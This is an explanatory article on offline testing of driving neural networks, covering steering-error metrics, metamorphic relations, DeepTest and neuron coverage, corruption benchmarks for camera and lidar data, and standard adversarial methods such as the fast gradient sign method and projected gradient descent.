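# Offline testing of driving networks with corrupted, adversarial and GAN-generated images

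## How a driving network is tested on its own

A driving network is a neural network that does some or all of the work of driving a car. It may mark the pedestrians in a camera image or convert the image directly into a steering angle. Before engineers let such a network control a vehicle, they usually test it alone. They give it a fixed set of images, taken on real roads or generated by a computer, and score its outputs. The network's output for one image does not affect the next image. This is offline testing, sometimes called model-level or open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, sometimes called online or system-level testing, the network runs inside a simulated or real driving system, and each output affects what the camera records next.

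Offline tests often use deliberately altered versions of an original picture, called the seed image. The alteration, or perturbation, can be a fixed effect such as noise, blur or fog, called a corruption. It can also be optimised to make the network err, which produces an adversarial example. Or a generative network, such as a GAN (generative adversarial network), can repaint a sunny road as a snowy one. Researchers have found thousands of errors with such images, but they disagree about how much they can learn from those errors about how a car would drive.

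### Two designs

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the older design, the modular stack, into sensing, perception, planning and control. Sensing gathers data from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of three-dimensional points. Perception uses those data to determine where the car is, where the lanes run, what the traffic lights show and which objects are nearby. Planning predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control converts the path into steering and braking commands, typically with conventional control algorithms. A typical network under test in this design is the object detector in the perception module, which takes in an image or a point cloud and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

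An end-to-end driving network handles perception, planning and control in a single model. Most of the early testing papers studied networks that take a front camera image and output a single steering angle. Newer networks output a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, released in 2026, takes video from up to seven cameras along with the car's recent motion, and outputs the car's intended positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

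A driving system's design affects what a tester can measure. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that each part of a modular stack produces complete intermediate outputs, but that errors propagate from one part to the next. A tester can therefore score the detector separately, though a missed pedestrian affects the steering only through several later steps. An end-to-end network usually provides no bounding boxes to inspect, but its score measures the driving output directly.

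### One offline test, step by step

For a steering network the right answers come with the recording. A person drives a car with a camera behind the windscreen, and the car logs the steering angle at the moment of each frame. That angle is the frame's label. The tester feeds the frames to the network, collects a predicted angle for each and compares the two. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, give the usual summary, the mean absolute error:

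MAE = (1/n) × Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|

Here xᵢ is the i-th of n images, f(xᵢ) is the network's prediction and yᵢ is the label. The network fails the test if the MAE reaches a threshold that engineers set in advance. They base it on their knowledge of the road, so a bend may have a different threshold from a straight. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) treated an average difference of 2.5° as the limit for calling two sets of offline results consistent. The example below uses that figure as its threshold.

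The main alternative is the mean squared error (MSE), which squares each difference before averaging and so weighs large errors more heavily. Its square root, the RMSE, brings the figure back into degrees. Five invented frames show how the two measures part company:

| Frame | Human angle | Predicted angle | Absolute error | Squared error | Pedestrians present | Pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
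| 1 | 0° | 1° | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2° | 2° | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5° | 4° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8° | 8° | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10° | 4° | 6 | 36 | 2 | 0 |

The absolute errors add up to 8, so the MAE is 1.6° and the network passes. The squared errors add up to 38, which gives an MSE of 7.6 and an RMSE of about 2.8°. The network would fail if the same 2.5° limit applied to the RMSE. A second network that erred by exactly 1.6° on every frame would have an MAE and an RMSE of 1.6°. The first network's RMSE is higher because of frame 5, where it turns the wheel 4° in a bend that needs 10°.

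The last two columns are for a different network, an object detector running on the same frames. Its labels are boxes that people drew around the objects. A detection counts if its box overlaps a drawn box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Here it finds 7 out of 10, or 70%. Recall doesn't measure false detections, so testers often report it with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that contain a real object.

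### What changes in closed loop

When the same steering network controls a car, the camera frames no longer come with labels. If the car turns too little at frame 5, it drifts towards the outside of the bend, and the camera then records a view that the human driver never had, so there is no logged correct angle for it. Stocco and colleagues therefore describe the error on a single frame as "uncomputable" in closed loop. A test must instead count a failure when the vehicle leaves its lane, breaks the speed limit or hits something.

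Different teams measure this differently. Ul Haq and colleagues measure the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane during a run, and count 1.5 metres as a departure. Sahu and colleagues use the driving score from CARLA, a driving simulator. The score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that covers 80% of its route, runs one red light and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 33.6.

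Closed-loop testing in simulation takes time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed around 350 hours to simulate a little over 700 scenarios, about half an hour each, and they first had to connect each network to the simulator's camera and steering. An offline test needs only stored images and a processor. Public datasets supply the images, which Stocco and colleagues give as a main reason why offline testing has been more common than closed-loop testing. Offline tests are also easy to repeat. A tester can run the same frame through a network again after repairing it, or run two networks on identical images. In closed-loop testing, two networks soon steer to different places and then receive different images.

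Offline testing also normally comes first in development. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) place it between building a prototype and deploying it, and warn that test data usually do not fully represent future data.

### Why engineers generate test images

That warning is especially relevant to driving, because cameras seldom record the conditions most likely to cause trouble. To collect real images of a snowstorm at dusk, somebody has to wait for one, drive through it and keep the sensors working. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a driving scene by 32 attributes, covering the road, the weather, the vehicles and the surroundings. If each attribute had only two possible values, there would be more than four billion combinations, though the rules of physics and traffic would exclude some of them. According to Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), collecting images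 manually becomes prohibitively expensive as the conditions multiply. Their DeepTest was an early tool for generating test images automatically.

Larger companies have the same problem. "It's impossible for us to simply collect every single possible scenario," NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026, according to ICT Business' *CES 2026*. NVIDIA also calls labelling rare driving clips expensive and slow. Annotators must go through the video from several cameras, work out which road user matters and keep the label consistent with the intended manoeuvre.

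One way to get labelled test images is to build the scene in a simulator, which can compute the correct steering angle from the shape of the road. The other is to start from a recorded image that already has a label and change only its appearance. If added fog hides part of the view but leaves the road where it was, the original label should still be correct, so one sunny drive can yield thousands of labelled images of bad weather.

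### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

Deciding whether an image's original label still applies after the image is altered is an example of a general difficulty in software testing. A test oracle is the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. For an accounting program, a clerk can check the total by adding up the column. For a program that learns its task from data, there may be no independent source of right answers, which testers call the oracle problem. Tian and colleagues argue that a complete specification for driving would amount to writing down the logic of a human driver. Even for a single image, there is usually no single correct steering angle, because a car can tolerate small variations.

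A metamorphic relation lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct output. It specifies how two outputs should relate when the tester changes the input in a known way. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester without a table of sines can still check a program that computes them, because sin(−x) must equal −sin(x).

Now take a sunny photograph of a road for which a network outputs 5° to the left. The tester adds rain to the photograph. Nobody knows the ideal angle, but rain does not move the road, so the output should stay close to 5°. If it jumps to 14°, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester has found an error without a label. "Close" needs a number. *DeepRoad* counts every image for which the two outputs differ by more than a fixed bound. The DeepTest version brings the human label back in, and accepts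 the output for an altered image if

(label − output)² ≤ λ × MSE

where the MSE is the network's own error on the unaltered images and λ is a factor that the tester chooses. For the network in the table above, with λ set at 2, the allowance is 15.2, which means an error of up to 3.9°. This rule has an odd consequence: the less accurate a network is on ordinary images, the more error it may make on altered ones.

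Neither version is a full substitute for a specification. The relation in *DeepRoad* tests for consistency, not correctness, so a network that steers into the ditch in both sunshine and rain satisfies it. The relation must also hold for the change made to the image. Rotating the image by 30° may well change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues left large rotations out of their error count. Adding rain is a safe change for testing steering but would be a poor one for testing speed, because a careful driver slows down in rain.

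### The Udacity networks

Much of the early research applied these methods to the same few networks. In 2016 Udacity, an online education company, held a public contest to predict a driver's steering angle from camera images, and ranked the entries by RMSE. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) lists only five training drives, totaling 1,694 seconds, or about 28 minutes. Three cameras recorded 101,397 frames in total. The test drive lasts less than five minutes (5,614 frames at 20 per second), all of it in sunshine.

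Several teams published their trained networks, and testers adopted them because anyone could download and run them. Ul Haq and colleagues reran three of them. The scores below use Udacity's scale, on which 1 stands for 25° according to the DeepTest paper, the only source for the unit that Ul Haq and colleagues could find.

| Network | Design | RMSE in the contest | RMSE when run again | MAE when run again |
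|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Computes the apparent motion between frames, then applies a convolutional (image-processing) network | Not listed | 0.049 | 0.034 (0.9°) |
| Chauffeur | Convolutional network, then a recurrent network with a memory of the previous 100 frames | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.055 (1.4°) |
| Komanda | Convolutional network that spans time as well as space, then a recurrent network | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.039 (1.0°) |

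*Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022) records that Komanda won the contest. *DeepRoad* includes another network, Rwightman. Its designers never published its details, but a metamorphic test needs only a network's inputs and outputs. DeepTest used three contest entries, Chauffeur, Rambo and Epoch.

An RMSE of 0.05 is a small error on a mostly straight drive, and Du and colleagues found that a network with an RMSE of 0.19 did little better than one that always predicts "straight ahead". Chauffeur's error rose by more than half when Ul Haq and colleagues reran it, probably because the software versions differed, so an offline test is repeatable only if both the software and the images stay fixed. The papers also label their errors differently. Tian and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.06 for both Chauffeur and Rambo, but the contest's RMSEs for the two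 were 0.058 and 0.056, so the reported figures are very likely RMSEs. If they were squared errors, the typical error would be about 6° rather than 1.5°.

The Udacity networks and their training data are tiny compared with those of 2026. The steering network that NVIDIA described in 2016, which several of the Udacity entries took as a model, had about 250,000 parameters; Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion. It was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), about 240,000 times the length of the Udacity drives. It runs in data centres, where developers use it to train smaller networks for cars. Driverless cars have also become a commercial service. Waymo's covered 14 cities in September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). An error rate measured on Chauffeur or Autumn cannot be used to estimate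 how often any of these newer systems would fail.

Newer driving networks are still tested offline, but against a recorded path instead of a recorded steering angle. *PixelPilot* (2026), an end-to-end model, has an offline score, the distance in metres between its predicted path and the human driver's, and a separate closed-loop score from the CARLA simulator. NVIDIA also reports both kinds of score for Alpamayo and gives an example of what the offline score leaves out: if the tested car changes lanes, the car beside it in the recording does not react. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that, on current benchmarks, offline scores close to human level only weakly reflect closed-loop driving.

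## Experiments with corrupted images and point clouds

Corrupted images are the simplest test images to make. The tester chooses only a type of corruption and its strength, so any number of networks can be tested on exactly the same images. In 2017 Tian and colleagues used DeepTest to apply nine types of corruption to frames from the Udacity drives. Later benchmarks standardised the corruptions and extended them to lidar.

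### DeepTest's nine recipes

Two of DeepTest's transformations change each pixel separately. In the experiments, one brightened the image by adding a constant between 10 and 100 to every pixel value, and the other raised the contrast by multiplying every value by a constant between 1.2 and 3.0. Pixel values normally stop at 255, so a contrast factor of 3 pushes every value above 85 to the maximum.

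Another four transformations shift, enlarge, slant or rotate the whole picture to imitate a different camera position. The shifts ranged from 10 to 100 pixels and the rotations from 3° to 30°. The remaining three, blur, fog and rain, mix each pixel with its neighbours. For fog and rain, the team combined several Adobe Photoshop filters.

### Neuron coverage

Nine recipes with adjustable strengths allow far more combinations than anyone could run, so DeepTest needs a way to choose among them. It borrows an idea from ordinary software testing. A line of code that never runs during a test cannot reveal its bugs, so testers measure code coverage, the share of lines that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the equivalent for neural networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. Here is an invented network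 of five neurons, with outputs scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Neuron | Output for the original frame | Output for a blurred copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, the original frame activates neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 40%. The blurred copy also activates neuron 2, which raises total coverage to 60%. At a threshold of 0.75, the two images together activate only neuron 1, and coverage is 20%.

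DeepTest's search starts from a seed image and applies two transformations at random strengths. If the resulting image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, DeepTest keeps it, tries the same two transformations again next, and later uses the new image as a seed. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another seed. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes every immediate gain and never goes back to look for a better combination.

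The guided search raised neuron coverage in the image-processing part of Chauffeur from 46% with 100 seed images to 88% with 254 images. Applying seven simple transformations to each seed image at ten strengths produced 7,000 images and reached 75% coverage.

### The errors DeepTest found

DeepTest's tolerance depends on the network's error on ordinary images and on the factor λ. With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues counted 6,339 errors in three networks.

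| Recipe | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| Seven simple recipes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Rambo in fog accounts for almost two thirds of the total errors. The counts can't be used to rank the networks, though, because their tolerances differed. Rambo had the lowest error on ordinary images and therefore the tightest tolerance, while Epoch had the highest error and the loosest tolerance. The more accurate a network was on ordinary images, the higher its error count.

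The total also depends heavily on λ. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 cuts the rain errors from 741 to 63 but leaves 2,801 of the fog errors, which means that many of the fog errors were large. With λ at 5, DeepTest counted an error only when Chauffeur was off by more than about 3.4° if the paper's error figures are really RMSEs, or about 13.7° if they are squared errors.

To keep large rotations and similar changes out of the count, the team filtered the simple recipes, discarding any setting for which the network's average error differed too much from its error on the original images. But this also removes settings at which the network steers badly on most images, which a tester would want to know about.

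The researchers reviewed the reported errors and judged the output safe in 130 of them, about 2%. However, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the published code and found many driving scenes that had turned completely white but kept their steering labels.

Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with two thirds of its foggy and rainy images and tested it on the remaining third. Its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images came from the same Photoshop recipe, so the improvement may not carry over to real fog.

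### Whether coverage tracks errors

Neuron coverage helps a tester only if images that activate more neurons also expose more errors. Tian and colleagues measured how coverage correlates with the steering angle, not with errors. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.78 for Epoch but about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo.

Two papers soon questioned the value of coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that high-coverage tests had probably found errors because they searched for adversarial inputs, and that coverage itself had contributed little. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title.

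Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Two of the eight were steering networks, tested on Udacity frames. The team added a term that favours evenly spread neuron activity to two standard methods of making adversarial examples. They raised coverage by giving this term more weight, and checked whether the sets with higher coverage fooled the networks more often. Only two of the 64 combinations of network, method and threshold showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and how often the networks were fooled, and 33 showed a negative one. For the steering networks, no correlation was higher than 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

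Part of the negative result may come from the method, because an optimiser that must also spread the neuron activity is less able to fool the network. The average success rate fell from 65% without the extra term for spreading activity to 35% when that term had its highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues reply that nearly a quarter of their image sets still fooled the network every time. The experiment gives little reason to expect a positive link, but it is weaker evidence that raising coverage does harm.

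Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided test generation with methods that use the network's gradients to calculate which pixel changes would increase its error. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed that the coverage-guided tests uncover fewer defects than the gradient-based ones. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, raised coverage during training instead. On one set of small photographs, a normally trained network correctly classified 13% of strongly attacked images, compared with 28% for a network trained for coverage and 71% for one trained on the attacks themselves.

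Researchers have proposed many replacements for the simple threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, Neural Coverage, which measures how widely each neuron's outputs vary and how the neurons vary together. In the paper's example, two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, giving a variance of 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though more images have been tested. Neural Coverage avoids this by excluding any image that lowers the figure, but the result then depends on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues reordered the same images, coverage fell by up to 10.42%.

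Some evidence does link coverage to fault detection. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests fail more often when they cover more of the pathways that its method marks as critical. Kim and colleagues also mention that Input Domain Coverage, which measures variety in the images themselves, correlates strongly with fault detection. Both measures differ from the one DeepTest used, which was the share of active neurons.

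The later studies undermine the use of neuron coverage to choose test images or to decide when a network has been tested enough, but they don't invalidate most of the errors DeepTest found. DeepTest used the human label and a tolerance, not coverage, to decide what counted as an error, and only 820 of the 6,339 errors came from the coverage-guided search.

### Standard corruptions with severity levels

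Another line of work gave up searching and fixed the whole list of test images in advance. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 corruptions in four families:

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
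| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how a network performs under disturbances that are new to it.

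Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For one corruption c, the corruption error is

CE = (sum of the network's error rates over the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same levels)

If a network's five error rates in fog add up to 250 and AlexNet's add up to 350, the network's corruption error for fog is about 71%. Its overall score is the mean of its corruption errors over all 15 corruptions.

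ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images. Its mean corruption error was 77%, so corruption removed much of its advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated how far each network's performance fell from its own clean score. By that measure, the newer networks were, if anything, slightly less robust than AlexNet.

This kind of score measures average performance, whereas adversarial tests search for the worst case, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

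### Corruptions for driving data

ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a random cloud pattern over a photograph, without accounting for distance. Real fog hides a distant lorry before it hides a near one. It also weakens lidar pulses, so a test of a car with a camera and a lidar has to alter both recordings consistently.

The most widely used driving version is 3D-Corruptions-AD, which Dong and colleagues made in 2023. They applied 27 corruptions to the public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to make KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, according to *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024). *RoboFusion* (2024) reports that they corrupted only the validation data, so the detectors still train on clean recordings.

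Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, chose ten corruptions and three levels for nuScenes, whose cars carry six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. Several of their levels have physical units:

| Corruption | Sensor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | Both | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | Both | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Laser beams left, out of 32 | Lidar | 16 | 8 | 4 |
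| Share of points removed | Lidar | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance of losing a camera frame | Camera | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Sensors out of line (chance of being applied) | Both | 1° (20%) | 2° (40%) | 3° (60%) |

For fog, the team converts the lidar model's settings into settings for the camera images, so that both sensors record the same weather.

PerturbationDrive is a software library with 41 ways to corrupt camera images, each with five levels. There are five kinds of noise, seven of blur, twelve of weather and lighting, four of distortion, six overlaid patterns and seven changes of colour. Some imitate real driving conditions, such as sun glare, smoke and raindrops. Others, such as zigzag lines drawn across the picture, have no obvious counterpart on the road. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) combined the library with 31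 ways to corrupt lidar data, most of them from 3D-Corruptions-AD and *MultiCorrupt*, for tests later repeated on a full-size car.

### Two recipes worked through

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a formula for raindrops on a camera lens. The brightness of each pixel becomes

new = (1 − L) × old + L × (t × old + (1 − t) × N)

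The mask L is 1 inside a streak of water and 0 where the lens is clear. The transparency t is a random number between two limits, and N is random noise that represents the distortion of light in the water. A pixel with a brightness of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 stays at 0.8 where the lens is clear. Inside a streak with t = 0.6 and N = 0.1, it becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The recipe also tilts the streaks at random angles, because rain seldom runs straight down a lens.

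The lidar recipe that Lambertenghi and colleagues use for fog, rain and snow relies on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a medium. The probability that a point at distance d survives is

P = exp(−αd)

where the tester sets α to control the severity. With α at 0.02 per metre, a point 10 metres away survives with a probability of exp(−0.2), or 82%. At 50 metres the probability is exp(−1), or 37%. The computer draws a random number for each point and deletes the point if the number is higher than P.

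A distant object loses points in two ways. The laser beams spread out, so fewer of them hit it, and the fog recipe removes a larger share of the points that return. If a pedestrian returns 100 points at 10 metres in clear air, the recipe leaves about 82. At 50 metres the same pedestrian would return only about four points in clear air, and the recipe would leave one or two. The recipe also adds false points close to the car, where real fog reflects some of the light back.

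Lambertenghi and colleagues chose this rule because a full physical simulation was too slow to run on a moving car. But under this rule P depends only on distance, so a reflective road sign and a dark coat at 50 metres lose the same share of their points, although the sign reflects much more light.

### Which corruptions hurt most

The corruption that causes the most errors varies between networks. In the DeepTest results, fog caused most of Rambo's errors, while Chauffeur made three times as many errors in rain as in fog. The *MultiCorrupt* results suggest why networks differ.

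Beemelmanns and colleagues tested five detectors that combine camera and lidar data. They used mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over a range of recall levels and averages the result over object classes. They measured a detector's resistance to a corruption by dividing its mAP on the corrupted data by its mAP on clean data.

CMT was the most resistant, followed by SparseFusion. CMT's training randomly withheld one sensor's data, so the network learned to work without it. SparseFusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data before it combines the results, which limits the damage when one sensor fails. TransFusion uses only the lidar to propose where objects might be, and performed much worse with motion blur, misaligned sensors and missing beams. BEVfusion relies early on an exact geometric match between the sensors, which makes it especially sensitive to misalignment.

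Accuracy on clean data did not predict resistance to corruption well. DeepInteraction and BEVfusion had the same mAP on clean data, 68.72%, but DeepInteraction was clearly less resistant. It combines images and point clouds early and gives them equal importance, so noise in either one spreads.

Resistance should be read alongside the raw score. For example, a detector whose score falls from 40% to 36% in fog has a resistance of 0.9, while one whose score falls from 70% to 56% has a resistance of 0.8 but still performs much better in fog.

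More recent results also depend on what the tester measures. When Lambertenghi and colleagues corrupted lidar data in 2026, the main effect was that the system missed objects, though it was still fairly accurate in locating the ones it detected. With an end-to-end steering network, camera corruptions often caused steering deviations that varied widely even when the average offline error was low. An average over thousands of frames can hide a few large errors, as the MAE did in the five-frame example.

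Current papers still use the 2023 benchmarks, but they test on different sets of corruptions. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tests on all 27 corruptions of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C. Their averages are therefore not directly comparable.

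### What the recipes assume

Fixed corruptions suit controlled comparison because a tester can increase the fog step by step while the road, traffic and light stay the same, which real weather does not allow. If one detector loses a pedestrian at fog level 2 and the other at level 3, the tester can attribute both failures to the added fog.

The comparison is fair only if the label is still correct after the corruption, and at high severities it may not be. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test image classifiers, leaves out severity level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. If a driving network misses a pedestrian hidden this way, a human could not have seen the pedestrian either, although a car in fog that thick should still slow down.

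Averaging the scores also involves a judgement about how often each condition occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score weights all 15 corruptions equally, so zoom blur counts as much as fog. The operator of a delivery van in Norway, where snow matters more than either, would do better to look at the separate scores.

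The largest assumption is that the synthetic corruption resembles the real condition. Tian and colleagues accept that their rain and fog may not match any real scene, since the position of the sun and the size of the drops vary too much. Real rain also makes a road shine, and a filter that only draws streaks doesn't reproduce this. For snow, *MultiCorrupt* also calculates the reflections from wet ground.

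As a check, *Diffusion-Based Restoration* uses real recordings from the DENSE dataset alongside KITTI-C. DENSE covers more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe and includes a further 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. Visibility in its fog ranges from 20 to 100 metres, so all of the fog is thicker than level 2 in *MultiCorrupt* and some is thicker than level 3.

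## Adversarial examples against driving networks

To make an adversarial example, the tester uses the network being tested to work out which small changes to an image would most increase the network's error. Adding synthetic fog, by contrast, alters an image in the same way for every network.

Most adversarial methods start from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error would rise if each pixel in an image became slightly brighter. They use it to adjust the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights.

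### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is the correct output, J is the network's error and ∇ₓJ is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by exactly ε. The tester sets ε in advance as the budget, the most that any pixel may change.

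An invented steering model, for example, takes an image of only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds the results to get an angle in degrees. The human driver steered at 0°, J is the squared error and ε is 0.02.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Gradient | Change | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.60 | 20 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
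| 2 | −20 | 0.30 | −40 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 10 | +0.02 | 0.82 |
| 4 | −15 | 0.20 | −30 | −0.02 | 0.18 |

For the original image, the model outputs 6 − 6 + 4 − 3 = 1°, an error of 1°. Each gradient entry is twice that error times the corresponding weight. After the step, the output is 6.2 − 5.6 + 4.1 − 2.7 = 2°, so the error has doubled.

If a network computes the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixel values, changing each pixel by up to ε can shift the angle by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This limit therefore tends to grow with the number of pixels, even when ε stays the same. Suppose a grey image has 128 × 128 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05° or −0.05°. With ε set to 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 steps in a normal image file, the angle can shift by 0.01 × 0.05° × 16,384, or about 8.2°. If the tester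 instead brightens or darkens each pixel by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only about 0.06°.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost like linear models. The gradient sign method works well, but this explanation is in doubt because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the method's step than in a random direction.

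### Projected gradient descent

In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack that takes one large step can fail to fool it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for single-step attacks with perturbation limits from 2 to 32 pixel levels, so a limit sixteen times larger made little difference.

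Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. If a step moves a pixel's value outside its allowed range, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest edge of that range. In the four-pixel example with α = 0.01, two steps raise pixel 1 from 0.60 to 0.62. A third step raises it to 0.63, and the projection brings it back to 0.62.

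In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked how much the result of a search for adversarial images depends on its starting point. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The final errors were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based method will find images that cause much larger errors, though they can't rule out a few isolated ones.

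They also give a definition of robustness that many later papers use. The tester first specifies a set S of allowed changes, such as all changes of at most ε per pixel. The network's score is then

average over images of [max over δ in S of J(x + δ, y)]

In words, the tester finds the most harmful allowed change δ for each image and averages the resulting errors.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

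A classifier fails when its output switches to the wrong class, for example from "stop sign" to "speed limit". A steering network outputs a continuous angle that shifts slightly with almost any change to the image, so the tester has to choose how large a deviation counts as a failure.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, set the threshold for a successful attack at 0.3 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. That is 7.5° if 1 stands for 25°, as in the DeepTest paper. They drew the resulting path on a road image and judged that the car would clearly turn the wrong way. With a higher threshold, all five of their attacks succeeded less often.

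They measured the deviation from the network's own output on the original image, not from the human driver's steering angle. An attack that happened to correct a badly wrong output would therefore count as successful.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, instead calculated a threshold from how far the car would stray:

sideways distance = speed × time × sin(angle error)

At 40 miles per hour, a car that strays one metre in 0.2 seconds has an angle error of 16.24°. At 20 miles per hour, straying one metre in the same time corresponds to an error of about 34°. By the same calculation, an error of 7.5° puts the faster car about 47 centimetres off course. The calculation is rough because it assumes the car travels in a straight line at the wrong angle, while a real car turns gradually.

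The lack of a boundary also rules out some attacks. Deng and colleagues left out DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack because both depend on features that only classifiers have. They adapted other attacks by replacing the target class with a target angle, set to the original output plus 0.3.

### Universal patterns, patches and access

The methods above calculate a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to images can make a classifier mislabel most of them. The same pattern often works on other networks too. One pattern, calculated beforehand, could therefore affect a driving network for a whole drive.

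A patch changes only part of the image, but may change it a lot. In the definition above, S allows almost any colour inside the patch and no change outside it. A patch can represent a physical object, such as a sticker on a sign or a poster beside the road. Slight changes to the whole image can't be reproduced physically in this way, because they would include changing the brightness of the sky.

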